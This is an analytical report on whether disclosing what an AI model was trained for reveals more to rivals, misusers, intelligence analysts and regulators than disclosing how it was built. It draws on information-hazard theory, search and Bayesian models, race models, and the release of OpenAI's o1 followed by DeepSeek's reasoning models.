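# What an AI model was trained for and how it was built: which disclosure reveals more

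## What developers can disclose about a model, and who learns from it

Companies and universities that build large AI models publish some facts about them and withhold others. Some of these facts concern what a model is for, such as the skills its developer wanted, the dangers the developer tested for and the customers it had in mind. Others concern how the developer built it. Rival companies, criminals, intelligence services and regulators read both kinds. Writers on AI policy have argued since at least 2016 that the two kinds carry different risks, so a developer might be open about only one of them. It is harder to say which kind reveals more, partly because the two are difficult to separate.

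### How a large model is made

A language model is a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers set the values of these weights by training the model in stages, which most of them describe only in outline. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, is an exception. The team released six models with 21.6 terabytes of training data, the code, 380 checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) and the logs of 58 training runs.

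Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computing. The model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in web pages, code, mathematics and scientific papers. The largest K2 model, with roughly 375 billion weights, was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens. Nearly every language model starts with this same objective, so an outsider learns almost nothing from it about the developer's plans. The choice of text reveals more. The K2 Team chose its mixture by predicting how well it would do on benchmarks, so the list of benchmarks is a fair guide to what the team wanted. A shorter stage called mid-training follows, using 1.9 trillion tokens with more emphasis on long documents, reasoning, code and records of AI agents at work.

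Fine-tuning then gives the model demonstrations of the behaviour the developer wants. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or a second model scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Textbook accounts put fine-tuning first, but the K2 Team reversed this order for its largest model. It trained five specialists by reinforcement learning (search, office work, tool use, scientific reasoning and instruction-following), merged them into one set of weights, and then used demonstrations to repair what the merged model still did badly. By naming those five domains, the team disclosed the model's purpose about as plainly as a developer can.

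Developers test the model throughout this process, ending with safety tests and red-teaming, in which people or programs try to make the model do harm. A developer can then publish the weights, as the K2 Team did (the largest model is a 758-gigabyte download), or keep them on its own machines and sell access. Anthropic, by contrast with the K2 Team, sells access. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has three short paragraphs on training data and process and close to 200 pages on tests. On method, it states that the data came from the public internet, public and private datasets, and other models. It gives more information about purpose, stating that later training aimed at the values in Claude's constitution, a public document on how the model should behave. Fable and Mythos have identical weights but different safeguards. Fable, for general use, has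 extra safeguards that block risky work in biology and cybersecurity, and Anthropic relaxes some of them in Mythos for vetted users.

### Purpose, method and weights

Every stage offers something of both kinds to disclose.

| Stage | Purpose disclosure | Method disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Benchmarks that guide the choice of data | Architecture, number of tokens, learning rates |
| Mid-training | Skills that the added data favours | Order of the stages, length of the texts |
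| Fine-tuning | Target skill or behaviour | The demonstrations and how many there are |
| Reinforcement learning | Kinds of task that earn a reward | Reward values, algorithm, practice environments |
| Testing | Dangers and skills that the developer looks for | Test code, ways of drawing out a hidden ability |
| Release | Intended users, uses the model should refuse | Design of the safeguards, filter thresholds |

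Weights belong in neither column. Anyone with suitable hardware can run them without knowing what the developer wanted or how it got there.

In *Clopen AI*, the AI safety researcher Krakovna (2016) proposed an early version of this split, in which developers would publish the code for the objective function, the formula that scores what a system does, and hold back the optimisation code that improves the score. The public would then see "what is being optimized for but not how", and could check whether the objective fits society's values. The idea is appealing but assumes that developers can separate the objective from the rest of the system, which they often can't.

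Take the reward that K2's instruction-following specialist received for admitting ignorance. On a question with a known answer, a correct reply earned 1, a wrong one 0, and "I don't know" 0.25. On a question that the model ought to decline, declining earned 1 and any attempt earned 0. Suppose the model gives probability *s* to the question having an answer, and probability *p* to getting it right if so. Attempting an answer earns *s* × *p* on average, and declining earns 0.25*s* + (1 − *s*). Attempting therefore pays only when

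*p* > 1/*s* − 0.75.

If the model is sure that an answer exists (*s* = 1), it should guess whenever it has better than a one-in-four chance of being right. At *s* = 0.8, it needs better than even odds. Below *s* = 4/7, or about 0.57, it should always decline, however confident it is in its answer. A reader can use these numbers to work out how much bluffing the K2 Team was willing to tolerate, which is a fairly detailed fact about the model's purpose. The reader can also use the same numbers in their own training run.

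Datasets can also reveal both what a model was trained for and how it was built. The material for this specialist includes a set of questions from NVIDIA on health, software engineering and law. The list of subjects suggests where the team wanted caution, and the questions are ready-made training material. A statement of principles can also be part of how a model is built. Chan (2026), in *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, notes that some developers use their descriptions of intended behaviour to shape the model during training. The EU AI Act's *Annex XI* also groups purpose with method, putting "what the model is designed to optimise for" in the same item as training methods.

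How a model was built can also reveal what it was built for. The smallest K2 model has a vocabulary of 64,256 tokens, while the other K2 models have 250,624, because the team built it for phones and other devices with little memory. An engineer who saw only the architecture could probably have guessed that purpose.

A fair comparison needs a rule for such cases. The simplest is to classify a fact by what it states and credit it with everything a reader can infer from it. The vocabulary size is then a method disclosure, and if an engineer infers from it that the model is meant for phones, that inference counts toward method. The team's decision to reward admitting ignorance is a purpose disclosure, while the size of the reward, 0.25, is a method disclosure.

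### Kinds of information hazard

The vocabulary for the risks comes from *Information Hazards*, by the philosopher Bostrom (2011), which defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone to cause it. The definition requires only a risk, so a paper on a plausibly dangerous technology can be an information hazard even if the technology turns out to be safe, a point emphasized in a summary for the research group Convergence Analysis.

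Five of Bostrom's types of information hazard matter here. A data hazard comes from specific information, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or, in AI, a model's weights, training code and datasets. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. For example, the idea that a fission reaction could make a bomb may be all a capable developer needs. The AI equivalent is the news that training towards some goal has worked, as when OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1 in 2024 without publishing the training recipe.

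An attention hazard is the risk created by drawing attention to something already public. Bostrom's example is a country that focuses its debate about defense on viral attacks and so lets an enemy know that viruses are a promising place to look. He argues that the enemy otherwise faces a "vast search task" because there are countless ways to do harm. Published red-team priorities and threat models (accounts of who might do harm with a model, and how) can shorten that search.

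Template hazards come from patterns that others copy. Bostrom's example is a bad role model, but he also mentions that a competitor may imitate a firm's processes and organisational structure. The way a laboratory arranges its teams and training pipeline is a pattern of this kind. In a signalling hazard, an act reveals a hidden quality of the person who performs it. For example, serious academics avoid subjects that attract crackpots for fear of looking like crackpots themselves. A developer's safety warning is such an act because it hints at how far the developer has progressed.

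In Bostrom's typology of information hazards, purpose disclosures fall mostly under idea, attention and signalling hazards, and method disclosures mostly under data and template hazards. The categories don't show which kind of disclosure is worse, because Bostrom expressly declines to estimate how common or serious the harms are.

He also has no separate heading for a distinction that matters a good deal with AI, between disclosing a developer's strategic intent (what it plans to build and why) and disclosing the direction in which a dangerous capability lies. K2's five domains reveal intent but don't point to any particular danger. Anthropic's system card reports that the model could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, though it can't replace the rare experts needed for a novel one. This reveals where a dangerous capability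 lies, but it isn't evidence that Anthropic wants to make weapons.

As Chan observes, a developer that tests for sycophancy presumably intends its model not to be sycophantic. But developers also publish tests of skills they are proud of, and *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) points out that good results help to sell the product. Readers therefore have to work out which tests reflect worries and which are advertisements if they want to know the developer's intentions, but not if they only want to know what the model can do.

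### Four readers

A rival developer has the staff and computers to act on a hint. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models what such a reader learns from a warning that describes no methods. In the model, a laboratory finds verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability and decides whether to publish it. Advanced projects produce dangerous findings more often, so a warning is also evidence of progress. The rival speeds up if, after seeing the warning, it thinks the laboratory is sufficiently likely to be ahead. Laboratories that are ahead have more to lose if a rival speeds up, so they withhold warnings more often, which makes a published warning weaker evidence of a lead.

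Suppose that 60 per cent of laboratories with such a finding are ahead, and that the rival will chase only if it puts the chance that the laboratory is ahead at 50 per cent or more. A warning is worth 4 to the laboratory, before subtracting the effort of preparing it, which varies. A chase reduces that value by 4 if the laboratory is ahead and by 2 if it isn't. In Ding's equilibrium, the rival chases after half of all warnings, and laboratories that are ahead publish at two-thirds the rate of the others. After a warning, the rival therefore puts the chance that the laboratory is ahead at exactly 50 per cent, rather than the 60 per cent it would estimate if publication were compulsory. The result depends on the assumption that danger and progress go together. Ding concedes that public records can't show whether Anthropic's warning of April 2026, about a model that found serious software vulnerabilities,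 changed OpenAI's schedule.

People who want to do harm with a model range from highly skilled to unskilled. *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (2019) adapts Bostrom's types of information hazard to this range. It adds the "product hazard", finished software that helps people with minimal technical ability. Models, code and data help those with some ability. Attention hazards help people who hadn't realised the technology could serve them, for example that a cloned voice is useful for fraud. Information about a model's purpose matters most for this last group. Information about method matters more for a misuser who already has a plan and needs to get past a model's safeguards. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) grades what a company might reveal about its safeguards, from a bare list of mechanisms up to filter thresholds,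 classifier weights and safety training data. The risk of helping an attacker rises with the level of detail.

Analysts at intelligence services or research groups try to work out what a programme is for from fragments that weren't meant to explain it, such as purchases, contracts and technical papers. Gaps are also evidence, though weak. In *AI System Disclosures* (2024), the US telecommunications agency NTIA remarked that when a developer describes architecture at length but says little about training data, a reader can't tell whether an executive chose that emphasis or the system itself accounts for it.

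The overseer is a regulator or an outside evaluator with privileged access. Under the European Commission's *Article 53* text, developers of general-purpose models must keep a technical file and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. Developers can also grant access by agreement. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version of its February 2026 risk report, and on Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions. An overseer with this access can check a model's stated purpose against how it was built, which the other three readers can rarely do.

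Information disclosed to help overseers may also help a developer's rivals. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) considers reports on how much computing power a developer gives to its own AI research, and warns that competitors who noticed a sudden increase might start to race. Developers know about the problem, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Microsoft's promise to publish its evaluations "with care taken to minimize information hazards".

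### The claim

The claim to be tested is that, given what a reader already knows, disclosing a model's purpose changes that reader's beliefs about a question more than disclosing how the model was built does. The question is either what the developer intends to do or which dangerous capabilities someone can reach and what direction of work leads to them. Four readers and two questions make eight cases, and the claim may hold in some and fail in others.

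Comparing the two kinds of disclosure has to take into account what the reader already knows. The K2 Team took the depth, width and attention layout of three of its models from Qwen3, an existing model family, so a rival who knows Qwen3 learns little from reading them again. The comparison should also use the kind of disclosures developers actually publish, a paragraph on goals and a table of settings, because a complete account of either would reveal far more than a fragment of the other. It concerns only what readers come to believe. A misuser who downloads a set of weights can do much more than before while understanding no more about the developer, so this added ability doesn't count for either side.

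Earlier advice on openness leans against treating a model's purpose as the sensitive part. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2017) generally welcomes openness about values and goals because he thinks it favours projects whose aims many people share. He worries more about sharing source code and scientific insights, which could tighten a race between developers, and sees openness about capabilities as mixed. He was judging the effects on society, not how much each reader learns, so he could be right about goals even if a rival learns more from them than from code. Where rivals or misusers do learn more from goals, though, his advice needs an exception for them.

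How much a reader learns from a developer's stated purpose for a model depends on how far the reader can believe it. If developers always told the truth, a stated purpose would almost by definition reveal more than the architecture about what the model is for. But a developer can write any purpose on a model card, whereas an architecture suited only to phones is expensive to fake.

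## How to compare the value of knowing the goal with the value of knowing the method

Rival developers and would-be misusers want to build something, so one way to value a disclosure to them is by how much work it saves. Intelligence analysts and overseers want to find out what someone else is building, so a better measure for them is how much the disclosure should change their beliefs. This report uses a small model of search for the first group and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, for the second. The numbers in both are illustrative, not estimates.

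### The work that a disclosure saves

Suppose a rival developer knows that one of *N* research directions leads to a valuable capability, but not which one. A direction might be a kind of task to train on or a skill to target in fine-tuning. The rival tests the directions one by one, at a cost of *s* each, until it finds the one that works. Turning that finding into a usable model then costs *E* if the rival must invent the method, or a smaller sum, *e*, if it already knows the method.

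The right direction is as likely to come first in the rival's order of testing as last, or anywhere between. The average number of tests is therefore (1 + 2 + … + *N*)/*N*, which equals (*N* + 1)/2. A rival with no outside help expects to pay

*s*(*N* + 1)/2 + *E*.

Knowing the goal, meaning the direction that works, removes the search cost. Knowing the method cuts *E* to *e*. The goal is worth more than the method when

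*s*(*N* + 1)/2 > *E* − *e*.

Suppose there are 20 possible directions, and development costs $30 million without the method and $10 million with it. Knowing the method saves $20 million, whatever a test costs. Knowing the goal saves $10.5 million if each test costs $1 million, and $52.5 million if each costs $5 million. The two are worth the same when a test costs about $1.9 million.

| What the rival has | Expected cost if a test costs 1 | Expected cost if a test costs 5 |
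|---|---|---|
| Neither goal nor method | 40.5 | 82.5 |
| Goal only | 30 | 30 |
| Method only | 20.5 | 62.5 |
| Goal and method | 10 | 10 |
| Weights | 0 | 0 |

Weights remove both costs and leave only the hardware to pay for, so to a builder they are worth more than any description.

Whether knowing the goal is worth more to a rival than knowing the method depends a lot on how large a training run is needed to test a direction. If a small model trained over a weekend can show whether a direction works, a rival can test all 20 and hardly needs to be told which to pursue. If only a full-sized training run can show this, knowing the goal may be worth more than knowing the method.

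Economists have long used models like this. *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* (1987) notes that in basic research there is sometimes "only one 'right' way of going about things", which nobody knows in advance. Fershtman and Rubinstein (1997), in *A Simple Model of Equilibrium in Search Procedures*, added a competitor. Two players search *N* labelled boxes for a single prize, like reporters phoning hotels to find a film star. Whoever opens the right box first wins it. If one player follows a predictable order, the other can open each box a step sooner, so in equilibrium both search at random. They often open the same empty boxes, and each wins half the time.

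Fershtman and Rubinstein don't consider a secret tip, but their model can be used to calculate the value of one. With 20 boxes and one searcher per side, a player who knows the right box opens it at once and wins unless the rival starts with the same box. That has a 1-in-20 chance of happening, and a coin toss then decides the winner. The tip therefore raises the player's chance of winning from 50 to 97.5 per cent, which makes it worth nearly half the prize. In a race, knowing the goal can be worth a good deal more than the tests it saves. The same may be true of knowing the method, since a faster developer also wins more often, but this model doesn't include any development after a box is opened.

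### How much a written method saves

Experiments with AI agents give some idea of the gap between *E* and *e*. In *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025) asked agents to reproduce 19 improvements that people had made in a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Every agent knew the goal, to reach a fixed score in less time, and had the code of the previous record. Without further help, the agents recovered on average less than 20 per cent of the time that the human improvement had saved. Given the improvement as pseudocode (an outline of a program in near-ordinary language), the best model recovered about 40 per cent. Adding two prose descriptions raised this to 46 per cent, its best result. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, generally did worse with a single hint than with none, probably because it attempted complicated changes and wrote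 faulty code.

Those agents are now old, and *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested much stronger models on a harder task. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a training technique that would beat a strong existing one. Human researchers had already found such a technique, in a paper that neither model had seen. Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human gain, after an adjustment for slower training, and Fable 5 achieved none. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which had probably seen the paper during training, still fell short of its result, as did Fable 5 when it had the full text.

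Method hints clearly help, but *e* stays well above zero even for a reader who has the whole recipe. Part of the remainder may be tacit knowledge, the practical skill that readers can't get from papers. Experienced engineers at a rival laboratory may need less help than these agents did, in which case both *E* and *e* are lower for them.

Neither experiment varied the goal, so neither measures how much work the search takes. They do show that much depends on how a goal is worded. A broad goal may leave most of the search still to do. The agents had the goal of beating a baseline, for example, but still had to search for an idea that would do it. The published idea was to have the model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Disclosing that idea reveals the method, because it states how to train, but it also shows an agent searching for ideas where to look.

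### Deciding whether to try at all

Savings matter only to an actor who would do the work. Suppose an actor values success at 40 and each test costs 1. Without help, the project has an expected cost of 40.5, so the actor stays out. Learning the goal lowers the expected cost to 30, so the actor enters, expecting to gain 10. A fairly small saving has added a competitor or an attacker. The option of giving up partway doesn't change the actor's first decision, because each failed test makes the next one more likely to succeed, so a search worth starting remains worth continuing.

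The same actor would also enter after learning only the method, at a cost of 20.5, so this example doesn't favour the goal over the method. Search must be the main obstacle for the goal to have an effect that the method wouldn't. If a test costs 5, an actor who learns the goal still pays 30 and enters, while one who learns only the method would have to pay 62.5 and stays out.

The reader's resources matter as much as the price of a test. A large laboratory might be able to develop the capability for 12 without the published method and 10 with it. The method saves it only 2, so the goal is worth more even when tests are cheap. An unskilled misuser might face development costs of 200 without the method and 150 with it. If they value success at 40, neither disclosure would make the attempt worthwhile, but access to the weights would. On these assumptions, the case that the goal reveals more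 than the method is strongest for rival developers.

Ding gives an example of a decision to enter. OpenAI reported that it began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours that somebody else had made a breakthrough. Mathematicians had known about the problem for decades, so OpenAI can't have learned the goal from the rumours. Presumably they made OpenAI think an attempt was more likely to succeed, much as the announcement of o1 may have done for OpenAI's rivals. The search model can't represent this effect, because its searcher knows from the start that one direction works.

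### What the search model leaves out

Often several directions work, and the more that do, the less a purpose disclosure is worth, because testing finds one sooner. If *K* of the *N* directions work, the average number of tests needed to find one falls to (*N* + 1)/(*K* + 1). With five working directions out of 20, this is 3.5 tests instead of 10.5. At 5 units per test, knowing a working direction saves 17.5 units, which is less than the 20 saved by knowing the method.

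A rival may already have a hunch about the goal. If it puts a 50 per cent chance on one direction and spreads the rest evenly over the other 19, it will test its favourite first and need only six tests on average. Knowing the goal is then worth more than knowing the method only if a test costs more than about 3.3. A well-informed rival learns less from a confirmed goal than a newcomer does, though confirmation might still persuade it to spend more.

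Information about the goal can also be partial, such as knowing which directions are dead ends. *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition* (Akcigit and Liu, 2013) models two firms that start on a risky line of research and can switch to a safe but less profitable one. A firm that discovers a dead end switches without telling its rival, because it gains if the rival keeps exploring that dead end. In the search model, each direction that a reader can rule out saves half a test on average. A list of ten dead ends among 20 directions therefore saves five tests, nearly half as many as knowing the goal would save. So a developer that announces which skills it has stopped training for may help its rivals a fair amount.

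A larger difficulty is that disclosing a method can also reveal the goal. The model includes a "method only" case, which is realistic for general-purpose techniques, such as a better way to schedule training runs. But a recipe usually includes the data and the reward, which suggest what it is for. Suppose a published method narrows 20 possible directions to five. The reader then needs three tests on average instead of 10.5, so the method saves 7.5 tests as well as the 20 in development costs. The goal is worth more only if a test costs more than about 6.7. A complete recipe for a particular capability reveals its goal outright, so the method is worth more than the goal whatever a test costs. The goal can be worth more only when the method disclosure is partial or generic. Many technical reports are both, but that reflects publishing habits rather than the relative value of goals and methods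 themselves.

Conversely, an experienced team that learns which skill a competitor trained for may be able to guess much of the method, which lowers the team's *E*. The model omits this effect because it holds *E* fixed.

### Inferring what a programme is for

An analyst who wants to know a developer's intentions needs to weigh evidence, not run a search or build anything. Suppose the analyst puts the odds that an AI programme has a military purpose at 1 to 9, a probability of 10 per cent. Under Bayes' rule, the analyst multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio of each new piece of evidence, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the programme is military than if it is civilian.

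The analyst first learns that the programme uses a common architecture. Military and civilian programmes use it equally often, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability that the programme is military stays at 10 per cent, however detailed the description. Next the analyst learns the fine-tuning target. If 60 per cent of military programmes and 5 per cent of civilian ones have this target, the ratio is 12, the odds become 12 to 9, and the probability rises to about 57 per cent.

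Of 1,000 programmes, 100 are military, and 60 of these have the target. The other 900 are civilian, and 45 of these have it. An analyst who finds the target is therefore looking at one of 105 programmes, 45 of which are civilian. Although the target is a telling clue, there is still a 43 per cent chance of an innocent explanation, because civilian programmes are so much more common.

The purpose disclosure reveals more in the example only because of the architecture chosen. If the network were instead designed for chips that go only into missiles, and 15 per cent of military programmes and 0.5 per cent of civilian ones used such a network, the ratio would be 30. Disclosing the method alone would then raise the probability that the programme is military from 10 to about 77 per cent. Purpose disclosures will tend to have higher ratios if developers with different aims share most of their methods,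 as they often do, but they lose this advantage where a method suits only one use.

The ratio also depends on figures that an analyst may not know well. If 1 per cent of civilian programmes have the fine-tuning target instead of 5 per cent, the answer rises from 57 to 87 per cent. If 10 per cent have it, the answer falls to 40 per cent. An analyst who has mostly studied military programmes can easily get the civilian figure wrong.

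Adding more clues doesn't always help. A second clue with a ratio of 12 would raise the probability to 94 per cent if it were independent of the fine-tuning target. But a dataset that the programme bought to train for that target is largely the same clue, so multiplying by 12 again would count it twice. This problem is common in real purchasing records.

Deception makes a stated purpose less informative. Suppose that every civilian programme describes itself as civilian, and so do 95 per cent of military programmes. The ratio is then 0.95, and the description lowers the probability of a military purpose only from 10 to about 9.5 per cent. A developer can also plant misleading clues. Akcigit and Liu recount that the mathematician Andrew Wiles, while working in secret on Fermat's Last Theorem, published one of his old papers every six months to hide the direction of his research. An overseer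 who can inspect the training data is harder to fool, so a stated purpose that survives this check has a ratio much further from 1.

Even when a disclosure is true, the decision to make it is also informative. For example, leading laboratories tend to withhold safety warnings. In Ding's numerical example, 70 per cent of laboratories with a dangerous finding are leading laboratories. Of these, 18 per cent publish the finding, compared with 28 per cent of the others. A published warning therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 0.64, which lowers the probability that the laboratory is a leading one from 70 to 60 per cent.

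### What rivals do when they know each other's capabilities

Researchers have used formal models of technology races to study a related question, whether competitors take more risks when they know how capable their rivals are. Disclosing what an AI model was trained for or how it was built can also reveal how capable its developer is.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability between zero and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score always wins. The winner's level of safety is its chance of avoiding a disaster that is equally bad for everyone. "Enmity" measures how much a team minds a rival winning. At enmity 1 a rival's success is as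 bad as a disaster, and at enmity 0 the team doesn't mind who wins.

The table gives the risk of disaster for two teams under their formulas. Skill can count for up to twice as much as dropping every precaution when the maximum capability is 2, and up to half as much when it is 0.5.

| What each team knows | Enmity 1, maximum capability 2 | Enmity 0.5, maximum capability 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 50% |
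| Its own capability | 33% | 78% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Ignorance is the safest condition in both columns. A team that knows neither its own capability nor its rivals' can't tell whether cutting corners would win the race or spoil a victory it would have had anyway. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, so the danger is greatest when every team is weak. When all capabilities are public, the leader takes risks if the runner-up is close behind. This makes public knowledge the most dangerous of the three conditions at high capability and high enmity, but it is safer than private knowledge at low capability and lower enmity.

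*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes the assumption that the top score always wins. In its model of two states, luck also affects who wins, and a parameter called decisiveness sets how much a lead improves a state's chances. A state that leads by half a point wins 62 per cent of the time when decisiveness is 1, and 95 per cent of the time when it is 6. In the model, public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge only when decisiveness is high. In the case plotted, this change happens when decisiveness reaches 6. Below that, the calming effect of discovering a wide gap outweighs the danger of discovering a narrow one.

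Their historical cases fit the model, but they chose one case for each combination of information and gap. The cases therefore illustrate the model rather than test it. In 1957 the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed it was far behind, and the United States built up its force quickly. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's four, and by 1965 it had more than 1,000. The false impression of Soviet capability had sped up the competitor it was meant to discourage. But this was partly a race to build more of a known weapon, and the model doesn't describe that kind of race.

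Two disclosures can teach a reader equally much and still have very different consequences, because a rival's beliefs aren't always a good guide to its actions. In Ding's example, when a laboratory's reward for publishing warnings rises from 4 to 7, the rival's estimate of the chance that the laboratory is ahead barely changes, from 60 to 61 per cent. But the chance that the rival speeds up after a warning rises from 61 to 100 per cent. If the reward stays at 4 and laboratories can also report to defenders in confidence, the chance that the rival speeds up drops to 8 per cent, while its estimate stays at 60 per cent.

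Knowing a rival's intentions may matter in a different way from knowing its capabilities. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models firms that share a risk of disaster, which grows as the technology advances. When that risk is high relative to profits, each firm wants to stop if and only if its rivals stop. If firms can't reliably observe whether the others have stopped, the race becomes a war of attrition in which each holds out, hoping the others will give up first. In that situation, a believable disclosure of purpose, namely that a firm has stopped, could make everyone safer.

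Armstrong et al. and Emery-Xu et al. both assume that every competitor already knows what it is racing towards, so their models can't be used to estimate the value of learning the goal. Emery-Xu et al. do suggest how the goal might matter, because they associate low decisiveness with a search through a wide space of ideas. Their example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942, the American and British governments were much surer that a bomb would work, and the United States was spending heavily to build one. If news that a direction works has the same effect in AI, it would save rivals a search and also raise decisiveness, which would increase the temptation to cut corners on safety.

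## When a rival learns that a direction works

A release without instructions can still change a rival developer's plans, because it removes doubt. Suppose a laboratory thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a new kind of training would greatly improve its models. A full attempt costs $10 million and success would be worth $60 million, so it makes sense to try if the chance of success is above one in six. The laboratory runs a cheap trial first, and it fails. A trial of a bad idea always fails, but a trial of a good idea also fails 70 per cent of the time, because the model is too small or the code has a bug. By Bayes' rule, the failure lowers the chance that the idea is good to about 15 per cent (0.14 divided by 0.94), so the laboratory gives up.

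Then a competitor releases a model that owes its success to the same kind of training, and the laboratory raises its estimate to 95 per cent. Another failed trial now lowers the estimate only to 93 per cent, and after five failures in a row it would still be 76 per cent. Engineers who would have taken a failure as evidence against the idea now look for a bug. Managers move staff and computers from other projects and can easily approve the $10 million. Some of the projects they drop may have been better, which is a drawback of following a competitor.

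In the search model, one test is always enough to recognise the right direction. When tests are unreliable, confirmation that a direction works is worth more to a rival than the tests it saves, because it also stops the rival from discarding the right direction.

### What OpenAI disclosed about o1

OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. The *OpenAI o1 System Card* (OpenAI, 2024) states that the o1 models were trained with large-scale reinforcement learning to reason in a chain of thought, a series of steps written before the answer. It describes the training data only in broad categories, such as web text, scientific literature and paywalled material from partners, and leaves out the details of the training method.

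The announcement, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), gave more detail about results. On AIME, a difficult mathematics exam for American school pupils, the company's earlier model GPT-4o solved about a tenth of the problems, while the full version of o1, which OpenAI hadn't yet released, solved 74 per cent. Two graphs showed that scores rose steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think.

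ChatGPT users saw only a summary of o1's reasoning. OpenAI gave several reasons for hiding the rest, including "competitive advantage", but it did publish chains of thought for several sample problems. In a talk posted on 4 October, some of its researchers also described how reinforcement learning had taught o1 to break problems into steps and correct its errors. The talk had the same title as OpenAI's announcement, *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024).

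| What OpenAI disclosed | Kind | Use to a rival |
|---|---|---|
| The training aimed at complex reasoning | Purpose | Little, since rivals already wanted this |
| The training was large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought | Method, in outline | Rules out many other approaches |
| AIME scores rose from about 10 to 74 per cent | Result | Justifies a budget |
| Scores kept rising with more training and thinking time | Result | A reason to persist and to use more computing |
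| Sample chains of thought | Method | Examples of what successful reasoning looks like |

A score measures what a model can do, so it is neither a purpose nor a method disclosure, but in this case the scores may have mattered more than either.

### How quickly DeepSeek followed

The Chinese developer DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model on 20 November 2024, 69 days after o1-preview. DeepSeek (2024) advertised "o1-preview-level performance" on AIME and on MATH, a set of competition problems. It also published a graph of AIME scores rising with the length of the model's reasoning, much like one of OpenAI's. Unlike OpenAI, it let users read the reasoning in full. Alibaba and Google also released reasoning models before the end of the year.

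DeepSeek released the finished model, R1, on 20 January 2025, with its weights and a paper on how the company had trained it. Each company reported its own scores, shown below.

| Model | Release | AIME 2024 | MATH | Codeforces rating (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | 44.6% | 85.5% | 1,258 |
| DeepSeek's preview | 20 November 2024 | 52.5% | 91.6% | 1,450 |
| o1 (scores from September) | December 2024 | 74.4% | 94.8% | 1,673 |
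| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 2,029 |

The table makes DeepSeek look somewhat better than it was. According to *Reasoning Revealed*, the company's own comparison put o1-preview's Codeforces rating at 1,428, which makes DeepSeek's preview only slightly better at programming. DeepSeek's preview beat o1-preview and several other models on three of six tests. R1's results were similarly mixed. According to *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*, it beat o1 on five of 11 benchmarks in DeepSeek's tests. Even so, DeepSeek roughly matched OpenAI within a few months.

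Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, congratulated DeepSeek on 28 January and wrote that it had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. His statement is good evidence that OpenAI's undisclosed method resembled the one DeepSeek published, but it doesn't show whether DeepSeek would have looked for that method as hard, or as soon, without o1.

### What the release added to the rumours

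Journalists began reporting in November 2023 on a secret OpenAI project to improve how models reason, first called Q* and later Strawberry. Rivals therefore had a rough idea of o1's purpose about ten months before its release.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has passed on an account of those months from a source he considers credible. According to the source, OpenAI had held back the improvements behind o1 for a while, and its employees believed that other leading companies had worked out something similar. The others were well behind, so the release helped them much more than OpenAI expected. Greenblatt concludes that secrecy about the method had worked surprisingly well, despite the press reports. He thinks rivals caught up afterwards partly because they learned a good deal from using the model, more than from the announcement, and partly because they hadn't been very motivated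 to copy OpenAI's work until they could see how good the results were.

Greenblatt's account is hearsay, and it fits DeepSeek's dates only loosely. A company would struggle to collect problems, train a model, test it and launch a public service in 69 days, so DeepSeek had probably started before September. In that case, DeepSeek may have expanded an existing project because of o1. But the account explains why months of rumours had so little visible effect. A rumour about a competitor's goal is easy to discount, whereas anyone could check o1's ability by giving it a hard problem.

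OpenAI's hints about method also narrowed the search. In *o1: A Technical Primer* (2024), the AI safety researcher Jesse Hoogland argued that the company had leaked enough to "tightly constrain the space of possibilities". He considered four possibilities. OpenAI might have sampled many chains of thought and trained on those that reached the right answer. It might have used a second model to score each step, searched through branching sequences of steps as Go-playing programs do, or trained the model on examples of mistakes and their corrections. A rival who tested them in random order would need 2.5 tests on average to find the right one. The primer came out in December, after DeepSeek's preview, so DeepSeek can't have relied on it, but the hints Hoogland used had been public since September.

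### The method that DeepSeek already had

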